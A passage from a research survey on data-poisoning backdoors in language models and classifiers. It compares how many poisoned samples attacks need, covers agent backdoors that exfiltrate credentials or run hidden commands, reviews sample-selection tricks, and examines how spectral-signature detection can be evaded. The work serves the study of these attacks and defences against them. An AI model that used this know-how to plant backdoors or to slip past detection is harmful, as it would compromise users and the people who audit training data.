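To test a different behaviour, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after the trigger. They resumed training from a published intermediate checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share of the resumed training data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

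The distribution of poisoned samples across batches also mattered. Training processes data in batches and adjusts the model's parameters once per batch. When the researchers put more poisoned samples into each affected batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, so putting many poisoned samples in one batch wastes some of them. In one test with entirely poisoned batches, the ASR became high after about four batches. At 1,024 samples per batch, that is roughly 4,000 samples, far more than 250. The result was the same whether Pythia had already processed 35,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

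They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a form of post-training that uses a small, selected dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to refuse harmful requests in general but comply when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned samples, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples had little effect on the attack success rate. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, behaved similarly. An attacker who increased the number of poisoned samples in proportion to the clean data would have supplied a hundred times as many as needed at 100,000 clean samples.

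### What a gibberish test leaves out

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that removes a model's refusals is harder to study at that stage because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse. But producing random text is a crude behaviour and may take fewer examples to teach than one that has to fit the situation. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

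Developers also train a model further after pretraining, before they release it. In the Pythia experiment, the ASR fell slowly when training continued on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps. Backdoors that had all reached nearly 100% ASR faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, and one faded faster than another at first but was stronger by the end. So the number of poisoned samples needed to install a backdoor may not be enough for it to survive further training. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not survive post-training.

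Further clean training can also make a backdoor harder to find by testing random strings. After the wholly poisoned batches, Pythia sometimes switched language in response to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly removed these responses, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

### Backdoors that act

Two experiments from 2026 used agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to add a hidden command that sends out the user's credentials, but only when the system date reached a chosen year. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, and so controls all the data. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted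 the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate was at least 90%.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even where 750 would have made up almost half of the data. Runs commonly installed it from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Success showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned data. Near the threshold, chance strongly affected the result. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

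Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a bigger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. They tested this narrowly, because they varied the number of benign examples only fourfold, and near the threshold the poisoned examples always made up a large share of the data, between about a fifth and a half. Their experiment does show that training a model to take a more specific action can require several times as many poisoned examples as training it to produce gibberish, though the models and training stages also differ.

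It also shows that clean data helps keep a backdoor from firing on ordinary requests. When benign examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. An attacker who adds too much poison therefore risks producing a model that visibly misbehaves in ordinary use.

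Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder attack, in which poisoning only the pretraining text had to make the finished agent run a malicious command whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoor had to survive three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, using about 500,000 short documents.

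Hu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 92.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model. They gave the model 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any of them contained the command. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. They justify using 32 attempts by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, which is reasonable for an attacker who wants one victim among many. But the 92.7% figure isn't comparable with the success rates of other attacks, which are usually based on one output per input.

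The 92.7% rate is for a trigger that occurs naturally in file paths on the target's machines. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of requests, and its success rate in a single attempt was 1.8%. If every attempt had an independent 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of requests, so the successes must have clustered on a few requests where the backdoor was more likely to work.

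Part of the gap between the two triggers may come from differences in the tests. Hu and colleagues tested the file paths with requests to set something up, where running a downloaded script is plausible, but excluded such requests when they tested the rare string. They checked that the models behaved normally on ordinary command-line tasks, but they report no test of the set-up requests with an unrelated path in place of the trigger.

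They then tried fewer documents, mostly with the rare string. Each row below is a single run, measured after all post-training.

| Poisoned documents | Model size | Training tokens | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 20.8% | 2.24% |
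| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0% |

These results fit neither a fixed share nor a fixed number of samples. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack success rate rose and then fell as the models and their corpora grew. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded slightly more often with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise. They stress that the backdoor persists with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the corpus, but it worked in only 0.07% of single attempts, about 22 outputs out of 32,000.

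The path trigger did no better with few documents. With 250, it never worked at any of the three model sizes, and with 2,500 it had no effect on the two smaller models after post-training. Hu and colleagues used documents of only about 200 tokens, so their 250 documents contained roughly an eighth as much text as the 250 used by Souly and colleagues, and the comparison is not quite fair. Still, these runs provide no evidence that 250 documents can plant a backdoor of this kind.

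In their main runs, Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of model size by training three models on the same poison and the same 100 billion tokens. The ASR in 32 attempts with the path trigger rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. This supports the idea that larger models learn more from the same poisoned samples, which would help offset dilution when the corpus also grows. The form of the poisoned documents mattered even more. Documents that described the rule in ordinary prose gave the 92.7%, while the same amount of poison written as sample conversations gave 3.2%.

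### When clean data strengthens the attack

In all of these experiments, clean data at most weakened the attack. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a backdoor failed without clean data and worked when clean data was added.

In the main experiment, researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists. Earlier research had shown that such a copy can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning, but this copy never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy answered 72% of test questions in German if the prompt contained the name,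 and none if it did not.

Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the longer training was not the reason. Adding more poisoned lists did not make up for the missing clean data either, since twenty times as many gave at most 4%. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked with 30% of them poisoned and disappeared at 0% and 100%.

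The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the false label "7", together with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch reliably turned new pictures of 0 to 4 into "7", but it worked on only 9.8% of the other digits. After they added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, it worked on 60.5% of them. When they instead added 9,000 more pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it worked on only 6.2%. So for the patch to work more often on the other digits, the added clean data had to show the same digits as the poisoned pictures. Gu and colleagues had similarly kept the original digits alongside their stamped copies.

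#### The regression model

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name), so the model cannot tell which of them goes with the trait. Let *u* be the effect that it assigns to the task and *t* the effect that it assigns to the trigger. With *n*ₚ poisoned and *n*꜀ clean examples, fitting the model amounts to minimising

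$$n_p(1-u-t)^2 + (a + q\,n_c)\,u^2 + c\,t^2.$$

The first term is the error on poisoned examples, where the two effects should add up to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent a penalty on moving away from the original model and act like extra examples in which the task or the trigger appears without the trait. The task takes up most of a prompt and the trigger very little, so a small change to the model's response to the task has a large effect, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. The number *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task.

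Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$t = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

The test questions contain the name but have nothing to do with number lists, so only *t* shows up in the answers. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Share of the trait that appears |
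|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | 3% |
| 100,000 | none | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000, same task | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, same task | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000, unrelated | 3% |
| 500 | 100,000, same task | 25% |
| 50 | 100,000, same task | 3% |

Without clean data, the model can fit the poisoned examples most easily by associating the trait with the task. Clean examples of the same task push *u*, the task's contribution to the trait, towards zero, so the model has to associate the trait with the trigger instead.

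The formula also fits the results of Pallakonda and colleagues, who tested their agents on the same kind of task they had used in training. The effect of the task was therefore visible, and a model trained on too few benign examples misbehaved with or without the trigger. Clean data limited the misbehavior to cases where the trigger was present, whereas in the German experiment, where the test questions left out the task, the backdoor appeared only when the training data included clean examples.

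Souly and colleagues may also have benefited from this. Their fine-tuning data always included as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned requests with harmful answers. The clean data they varied a hundredfold were ordinary instructions. Their result therefore shows that unrelated data do little to dilute a backdoor when the model also sees a matching set of refusals, and the attack might have worked differently without those refusals.

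#### A reason for constant counts

With unlimited clean data of the same task, the formula approaches

$$t = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p},$$

which depends on the poison count and not on the share. This is the kind of explanation that the theory of Seddik and Seddik could not provide. It works because clean examples never contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no further reason to ignore it. The only thing holding *t* back is the penalty *c*, which stays the same size as the dataset grows.

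In the model of Seddik and Seddik, by contrast, clean inputs vary a little along the trigger's direction, so each additional clean input provides some evidence against the trigger. This evidence grows with the dataset, which leads to a rule about the share of the data, such as the π^(−1/4) law. If this correctly reconciles the two, a rare string should need a fixed count, while a trigger that is common in clean data should need something closer to a share. The path trigger of Hu and colleagues is closest to the second case, but its runs with few documents ended at or near zero, so they cannot test the prediction.

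In one setting, a large enough number of poisoned examples worked without any clean data, which the regression formula cannot predict. The formula also does not account for batches.

#### When dilution does weaken the backdoor

Clean data could not make an attack succeed when there were too few poisoned lists. Qwen3-8B, the model in the main German experiment, began to learn the backdoor from about 500 poisoned lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, needed a few thousand poisoned lists in a training set of 30,000.

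At very low ratios, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. Qwen3-8B was trained in batches of 128, so 500 poisoned lists average one per batch in a dataset of 64,000 lists. The smallest successful attack already averaged less than one per batch. The minimum of about 500 may therefore depend on the proportion of poisoned lists as well as their number, and could be higher in a larger dataset.

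Backdoors seem to work at a much lower density of poisoned data in pretraining. If a batch holds 4 million tokens, 250 documents in 260 billion tokens amount to one poisoned document in every 260 batches, and the gibberish backdoor still worked. The difference may be in how much each sample changes the model. Several hundred random tokens after a trigger produce a large error that the model can reduce only by learning the rule, whereas a list of numbers contains only a faint trace of German, and updates from clean batches could easily reverse its effect. Clarke and colleagues did not test this explanation or study pretraining.

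### Side effects follow the share

A backdoor attack may also make the model slightly worse on clean data, and this effect does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, pretrained language models with different shares ε of corrupted text and measured the relative rise Δ in perplexity on clean text. They did not plant a backdoor, so their exponents cannot decide between a count and a share for attack success. They found approximately

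$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where *a* was not a whole number and, like *C*, changed with model size and training time.

That was unexpected, because a simple argument gives *a* = 2. A small amount of poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that shift. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training objective varies smoothly with ε around a well-behaved minimum.

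To get other exponents, they solved a regression problem in which a few clean examples are extremely large. The probability that an example exceeds a size *s* falls as *s* to the power −*q*, and the learner clips large values. A high clipping level preserves the information in rare clean examples but gives the poison more influence. With the best compromise, the exponent depends on how much data there is for each dimension of the problem:

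| Amount of data | Exponent *a* | With *q* = 3 | Damage after a tenfold cut in ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows in step with the dimensions | *q*/(*q* + 2) | 0.6 | 4 times smaller |
| Far exceeds the dimensions | 2 − 2/*q* | 1.33 | about 22 times smaller |

In the first case, the effect on each dimension depends on how many poisoned samples fall on it, which on average is the total number of poisoned samples divided by the number of dimensions. If the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the data, as parameters do under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, keeping that count constant requires poisoning a constant share of the data. In both cases, a fixed number of poisoned samples does less damage as the dataset grows.

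An attacker who needs only a fixed number of samples would therefore be harder to notice at larger scales, because the backdoor stays while its side effects shrink. Halder and colleagues corrupted larger shares of the text than backdoor attacks do, so applying their exponents to a few hundred documents is an extrapolation. The side effects are already hard to see at the sizes tested so far. Even with 0.1% of the data poisoned, Hu and colleagues' models had average benchmark scores within one point of clean models' scores after pretraining.

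### Where a fixed number is enough

The experiments differ a great deal in how hard they tested the idea.

| Experiment | Change in the amount of clean data | Poison count |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis, pictures with captions | 60-fold | 300 worked throughout, 75 up to about a million pictures |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, gibberish | over 20-fold with model size, fourfold without | 250 worked, 100 did not |
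| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning, harmful answers | 100-fold | similar success at equal counts |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning, hidden command | fourfold | none below 750, common from about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, pretraining, command after post-training | nearly sevenfold with model size, in single runs | none at 250, erratic up to 50,000 |

The case that an attacker needs a fixed number of samples is strongest when the poisoned samples openly show a simple behaviour, the trigger is rare in clean data, and the model is tested soon after it has seen the poison. Under those conditions, assuming that the attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data greatly overstates the number of poisoned samples required. This holds for fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean samples and for pretraining with up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens.

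The number of poisoned samples needed depends on the behaviour, the model and the training stage, so 250 is not a general figure for backdoors. Even for the simplest behaviours, the number may rise slowly with dataset size, as the 75 pictures of Carlini and Terzis suggest. Many older results can't show whether the number or the share matters, because the two are equivalent at a fixed dataset size. For example, Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human-preference data failed to produce a universal backdoor. The study would have to be repeated with more data to show whether the attacker needs a certain share or a certain number of samples.

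The evidence doesn't yet show that a small fixed number of samples is enough for a backdoor that is planted in pretraining and must still trigger an action after post-training. Only attacks using about 500,000 poisoned documents had high success rates. An attacker would have to get all of those documents into the corpus, and the cost would depend on how developers collect it. The attack worked better on larger models, so the number needed may fall with scale, but Hu and colleagues tested nothing larger than 4 billion parameters.

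## Why do some attacks need far fewer poisoned samples than others?

Attacks on the same model and dataset can differ severalfold in how many poisoned samples they need. Much of the variation comes from how well a poisoned sample's label can be predicted without the trigger. A poisoned sample tends to be most effective when the rest of its content suggests a label other than the target and the trigger rarely appears with any other label.

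### Samples that the model keeps forgetting

Attackers in most published experiments randomly choose which samples to poison. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, found that many samples chosen this way contribute little to the attack. They trained VGG-13, a 13-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 plus poisoned samples equal to 5% of the clean images, and counted how often the model "forgot" each poisoned sample, meaning it gave the target label at one point in training and a different label at the next. The model never forgot roughly 62% of the poisoned samples. Removing the least-forgotten samples first had almost no effect on the attack success rate until about 60% of all the poisoned samples were gone, whereas removing the most-forgotten ones first weakened the attack faster than removing samples at random.

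This fits Turner and colleagues' point that training gives more weight to examples the model does badly on. A sample that the model repeatedly forgets keeps producing large errors, which the model can reduce by relying more on the trigger.

To find the most effective samples, Li and colleagues ran a trial with the number of poisoned samples they meant to use, replaced the ones the model forgot least often with random new candidates, and repeated this 15 times. With 500 poisoned images, equal to 1% of the clean data, the average attack success rate rose from 87.1% to 92.3%. An attacker can't find the best samples just by poisoning thousands of images in one trial and keeping the most-forgotten ones, because with that much poison the model learns the trigger so easily that the number of samples it forgets more than once barely grows.

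They also developed a faster version, which first measures how much the trigger changes the gradient of the loss for each image and keeps the images with small changes. Poisoning the 500 images with the smallest change worked worse than a random choice, which they attribute to a lack of variety. Drawing 500 at random from the 5,000 with the smallest change worked better than both a random choice and the original search. With this filter and a much shorter search, the attacker needed 50% to 65% fewer samples to match the best ASR of random selection when the victim used the same network and training settings as the attacker's trials. Changing the behaviour had a much larger effect in the language-model experiments, where it moved the count from a few hundred to hundreds of thousands.

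### Samples near the decision boundary

When the attacker uses false labels, samples near the boundary between two classes are usually less efficient to poison than random ones, even though a small push moves them across it. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, He, Xing and colleagues (2023) trained a stand-in model on clean data and poisoned the images for which its confidence in the true class and the target class was nearly equal. The table shows the ASR for a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, without a defence and with each of three defences.

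| Poisoned images (share of training set) | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 near the boundary (0.1%) | 91.8% | 18.7% | 27.4% | 23.7% |
| 100 near the boundary (0.2%) | 93.6% | 20.2% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| 250 near the boundary (0.5%) | 96.7% | 23.5% | 33.1% | 28.4% |
| 500 near the boundary (1%) | 98.4% | 24.2% | 34.8% | 30.6% |
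| 100 at random (0.2%) | 99.9% | 0.5% | 16.8% | 1.1% |

Spectral Signatures removes training samples whose internal representations in the network are unusual for their label. Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for samples that the model learns suspiciously fast, and Neural Cleanse searches the trained model for a small pattern that makes it predict a particular label.

Boundary sampling doesn't explain why the attack needed only 50 images, or 0.1% of the data. In another experiment with the same network, dataset and trigger, 50 random images gave an ASR of 97.2%, while boundary sampling needed between 250 and 500 to reach that rate. It does help the attack survive defences, but even then most triggered inputs no longer received the target label. Poisoning ten times as many images raised the ASR by only 5.5 to 7.4 percentage points under the three defences. He and colleagues suggest that a larger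 set has to include images farther from the boundary, which are easier to detect.

They explain the trade-off with a simplified classifier. Two classes form discs of radius *r*, and the attacker adds a trigger to one point from the first class and gives it the second class's label. The classifier draws a straight boundary with the widest possible gap on either side. If the poisoned point ends up at a distance *d* from the centre of its original class, the boundary lies halfway between that point and the edge of the disc, at a distance of (*d* + *r*)/2 from the centre. A trigger of strength α, at an angle θ to the line from the centre to the poisoned point, moves the whole class α cos θ towards the boundary. The ASR therefore increases with

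$$\alpha\cos\theta - \frac{d+r}{2}.$$

A smaller *d* brings the boundary closer to the original class, so the same trigger pushes more inputs across it. But it usually also leaves the poisoned point farther from the class it is labeled as, so the point stands out as an outlier.

An attacker can make *d* too small. If the poisoned point lies too deep inside its original class, no straight boundary can separate it from the clean points, and a classifier that allows a few errors will not fit it, so the attacker has to poison more samples. He and colleagues argue that boundary samples could be more effective in such cases, but random samples did better in nearly all of their tests on undefended models. A mixture of 70% boundary and 30% random images recovered most of the loss. With 100 images, it gave 98.5% without a defence and 17.5% after Spectral Signatures.

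### The cost of correct labels

In a clean-label attack, the model can learn each poisoned sample's label from its content without using the trigger, which is why Turner and colleagues' stamped pictures mostly failed without distortion. An attacker can compensate by using more samples, distorting them more strongly, or choosing samples that are hard for the model to recognise. Samples near the decision boundary do help in this kind of attack, because a model that nearly mistakes a bird for an aeroplane is more likely to rely on the patch.

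Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, applied this idea to film reviews and hate speech, with training sets of 6,920 to 22,500 texts. They trained a stand-in classifier and calculated the probability it gave to the correct label of each text in the target class. They then compared three strategies: poisoning the texts with the lowest probabilities, those just above 50%, and those just below 50%. Poisoning the texts with the lowest probabilities generally worked best. This strategy raised the ASR significantly over random selection, with little or no loss of clean accuracy, for triggers that included rare words, a fixed sentence and a biblical writing style. You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, also proposed a way to select samples for clean-label attacks that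 use a language model to rewrite texts in a chosen style.

Li and colleagues found that choosing which images to poison helped more when the labels were correct. With 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, their faster selection method raised the ASR of a clean-label attack by about 7 to 17 points over random selection, whereas their original search had gained about 5 points on average with false labels. This may be because a random draw from the target class contains many easily recognised pictures that teach the model almost nothing about the trigger.

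In return, the attacker avoids the mismatched labels that a person inspecting the data might notice. Correct labels can also help against automatic checks. In He and colleagues' tests with randomly chosen samples at a poisoning ratio of 0.2%, Spectral Signatures reduced the ASR of the dirty-label patch from 99.9% to 0.5%, but reduced that of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack only from 90.3% to 87.2%. The training also differed, as the victim trained from scratch in the dirty-label test but fine-tuned an existing model in the clean-label test. Other defences did work against the clean-label attack, with Anti-Backdoor Learning reducing its ASR to 0.8% and Neural Cleanse to 8.9%.

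Careful selection may make the poisoned samples easier to detect. Kirci and Gursoy's best strategy picks the texts on which a classifier trained on clean data has the highest loss. A person reading these texts would find their labels correct, but a filter that ranks training samples by loss, like the one Turner and colleagues used, would probably put many of them near the top.

### Triggers that already occur in clean data

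If a trigger word already appears in clean texts with other labels, those texts teach the model not to rely on it. Suppose a word occurs in *m* clean reviews, half of them positive, and the attacker inserts it into *n* other positive reviews. The share of reviews containing the word that are positive is then

$$\frac{n + m/2}{n+m}.$$

To raise this share to 95%, the attacker needs *n* = 9*m* poisoned reviews, or 900 if the word occurs in 100 clean ones. If the word occurs in no clean reviews, a single poisoned review makes the share 100%, although the model will need more than one to learn the rule. This calculation ignores the other words in each review, which a real network also uses. But it illustrates how a common trigger could require poisoning a certain proportion of the dataset, since *m* grows with the dataset.

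An attacker can also exploit patterns already in the data. BITE, a clean-label attack, finds words that already appear disproportionately under one label and adds such words to texts in the target class. In many of Kirci and Gursoy's tests, however, selecting which samples to poison made simpler triggers more effective than BITE.

When the trigger is very easy to learn, it may hardly matter which texts contain it. Li and colleagues inserted a single word at a fixed position in news articles and gave them a false label. Selecting which articles to poison raised the attack success rate by only about one percentage point, much less than it did for images.

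### Six samples out of how many?

ProAttack, introduced in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023), has the lowest poisoned-sample counts. It targets prompt-based classifiers, which put a question before each text and have a language model fill in the answer. The attacker puts one question, the trigger, before some texts from the target class and a different question before all other training texts. The labels are correct, and the trigger doesn't look out of place because every text has a question.

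ProAttack has several advantages that the number of poisoned samples doesn't reflect. The trigger never appears with another label, because the attacker controls which question goes with which text. The trigger can also be long relative to the text. The example question for film reviews has eight words, while the reviews average about 19, though how much of the question sets it apart depends on the wording of the clean one. The target behaviour is also easy, because the model only has to choose one of a few labels that it is already learning to use.

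The claim that six samples are enough comes from very small training sets, with 16 texts per class, or 24 for OLID. TREC has 96 texts in its usual six-class form. These are the results for six poisoned samples:

| Dataset | Training texts | Six as a share of all texts | Six as a share of the target class | ASR, GPT-Neo | ASR, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 32 | 18.75% | 37.5% | 96.2% | 84.2% |
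| MR (film reviews) | 32 | 18.75% | 37.5% | 63.8% | 90.4% |
| CoLA (grammar) | 32 | 18.75% | 37.5% | 97.4% | 91.5% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 48 | 12.5% | 25% | 97.5% | 77.8% |
| TREC (types of question) | 96 | 6.25% | 37.5% | 95.4% | 99.3% |

Zhao and colleagues write that six samples gave an ASR of over 95% on MR with GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but their table gives 63.8%. The ASR on MR fell from 63% with two samples to 48% with four, then rose to 83% with ten. On the other four datasets, it did exceed 95% with six samples. With BERT, an older language model, the ASR exceeded 95% only on TREC.

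These success rates include ordinary mistakes. With two poisoned samples on SST-2, GPT-Neo had an attack success rate of 52%, but it misclassified 23% of clean reviews. The attack also lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2, from about 88% with prompts and no poison to 80% with ten poisoned samples, although someone with only 32 labelled texts may not have enough test data to notice.

Six samples out of 32 are therefore not comparable with 50 images out of 50,000. At the same share of the full SST-2 training set of 6,920 texts, the attack would need about 1,300 samples. Six might still be enough on the full set, but the few-shot experiments can't show this. Zhao and colleagues also achieved ASRs of nearly 100% on full-size training sets, but those runs did not produce the six-sample result.

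*A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, a March 2026 Help Net Security news report on a later ProAttack study, also states that six samples were enough in some cases, and that none of four established defences eliminated the attack on every dataset. "Nearly undetectable" seems too strong, at least for the original version. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on SST-2, a defence that rewrites each input with a different sentence structure reduced the ASR from 100% to 41%, though clean accuracy also fell from 92% to 75%.

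The later study also found that the victim's training method can make a backdoor harder to plant. When the researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of parameters instead of all of them, the attack success rate dropped substantially. The protection weakened as LoRA trained more parameters. Zhao told Help Net Security that the right setting depends on the task, which limits LoRA as a general defence.

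ProAttack may also be hard to transfer to a new task. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) criticises it for being task-specific and relying on manually written prompts, which tend not to be the most effective.

### Choosing samples for an unknown model

An attacker who poisons a public dataset usually doesn't know which model the victim will train. Carefully choosing which samples to poison often still helps in this case, but less. When Li and colleagues changed the victim's network or training settings, their faster selection method still reduced the number of poisoned samples needed by about 20% to 60% in most cases.

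Their results for the original search suggest that the optimiser, the rule for updating the model's parameters, matters more than the network. They tested 16 set-ups on CIFAR-10, combining four networks with two optimisers. When the victim used the same optimiser as the attacker's trials, selection raised the ASR by 5.8 to 7.3 points, whatever the network. When the victim used the other optimiser, the gain ranged from 0.3 to 5.7 points. The two set-ups with the smallest gains were also the two in which selection made no clear difference on another image dataset.

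Boundary samples chosen with one model transfer only partly to another. He et al. had a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 each choose 100 images, and 67% of the choices were the same. But when they used the ResNet's choices against a VGG-16 victim and applied the Spectral Signatures defense, the advantage over random selection fell from about 20 points to 10. For text, Kirci and Gursoy report that selections transfer especially well between transformers, the family of models that includes BERT.

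All three selection methods assume that the attacker can read the clean training set, or a similar one, and train a model on it. An attacker who can alter only part of the data also has fewer samples to choose from. He et al. tested this by letting the attacker poison a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images it could access. When the accessible portion shrank from 10% of the training set to 1%, the ASR of boundary sampling after the Spectral Signatures defence fell from 15.7% to 8.5%, though the number of poisoned images also fell, from 500 to 50. Without a defence, poisoning 50 random images still gave an ASR of 97.2%, so a simple patch attack with false labels hardly needs selection if nobody checks the data.

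## Does a smaller attack escape detection?

A smaller attack can be harder to detect with one kind of check and easier with another. Using fewer poisoned samples leaves less for someone inspecting the training data to find, but it makes little difference to a defender who has only the finished model. A smaller trigger is harder for people to notice, but some detectors find small triggers most easily.

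Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, divide defences by whether they act before or during training, on the trained model, or while the model is in use. Each stage makes something different more expensive for the attacker:

| What the defender examines | What the defender needs | What it makes riskier for the attacker |
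|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data, and usually a model trained on it | Poisoning many samples, or samples unlike others with the same label |
| Finished model | The model and some clean examples | Using a small trigger that works on every class |
| Inputs during use | The running model | Using a trigger that overrides the rest of the input |

### Spectral signatures

Spectral Signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry introduced in 2018, searches the training data for poisoned examples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes all the examples with one label, and records the network's internal representation of each, typically a few hundred numbers from the layer before the output. If an attacker has labelled stamped frogs "bird", the examples labelled "bird" include a large clean group and a small poisoned one, and the network may represent the two differently.

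Suppose that a fraction ε of these examples carry the trigger, and that their average representation lies a distance Δ from the clean average. The overall average then moves εΔ towards the poisoned group. The clean group's centre is now εΔ away from the overall average, and the poisoned group's centre is (1 − ε)Δ away. Along the line between the two centres, the separation adds a variance of

$$(1-\varepsilon)(\varepsilon\Delta)^2 + \varepsilon\big((1-\varepsilon)\Delta\big)^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2.$$

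If Δ is 10 standard deviations of the clean data, 5% poison adds 4.75 times the background variance, and 0.1% adds only 0.1 times.

The defender finds the direction in which the representations vary most and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model on the rest. According to *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the number removed is 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples, so the defender has to guess how many samples are poisoned.

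This works only if the poison determines the direction of greatest variance. Suppose that a label has N examples, each represented by d numbers, and that clean representations vary equally in every direction. A standard result on random matrices then implies that the direction of greatest variance reveals the poison only if the poison adds more than about √(d/N) times the background variance. With 5,000 examples and 512 numbers, the threshold is 0.32. At Δ = 10, about 16 poisoned examples reach it. Five poisoned examples, or 0.1%, are too few, even though each lies about ten standard deviations from the clean mean and would be obvious to anyone who knew which direction to check. Real representations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes the threshold higher in practice.

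The fraction ε is the poisoned share of the images with the target label. When He and colleagues patched 100 random CIFAR-10 images, these were 0.2% of the training set but about 2% of the images with that label, and Spectral Signatures almost eliminated the attack. Δ matters even more because it is squared, so halving it hides the attack about as well as removing three quarters of the poisoned images. This probably explains why the samples that He and colleagues took from near the decision boundary survived the filter better.

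### What the scaling laws imply for detection

Seddik and Seddik did not apply their budget curves to spectral signatures, so the following comparison is an inference from their formulas.

In their model, with T = 1, the trigger moves poisoned inputs α standard deviations away from the clean ones. When the poisoning ratio π is small, it is close to the share of poisoned inputs among those with the target label, so the trigger adds a variance of about πα² to that group. The same quantity determines how well an attack on a linear classifier works. An ASR of 0.9 with S = 1.5 requires πα² to be about 6.3, so the added variance is the same at every poisoning ratio.

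Against a feature learner, the attacker has to hold πα⁴ constant instead, so πα² falls with the square root of π:

| π (share of source class) | Added variance, linear | Added variance, feature learner (limit) | Added variance, feature learner (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 6.3 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
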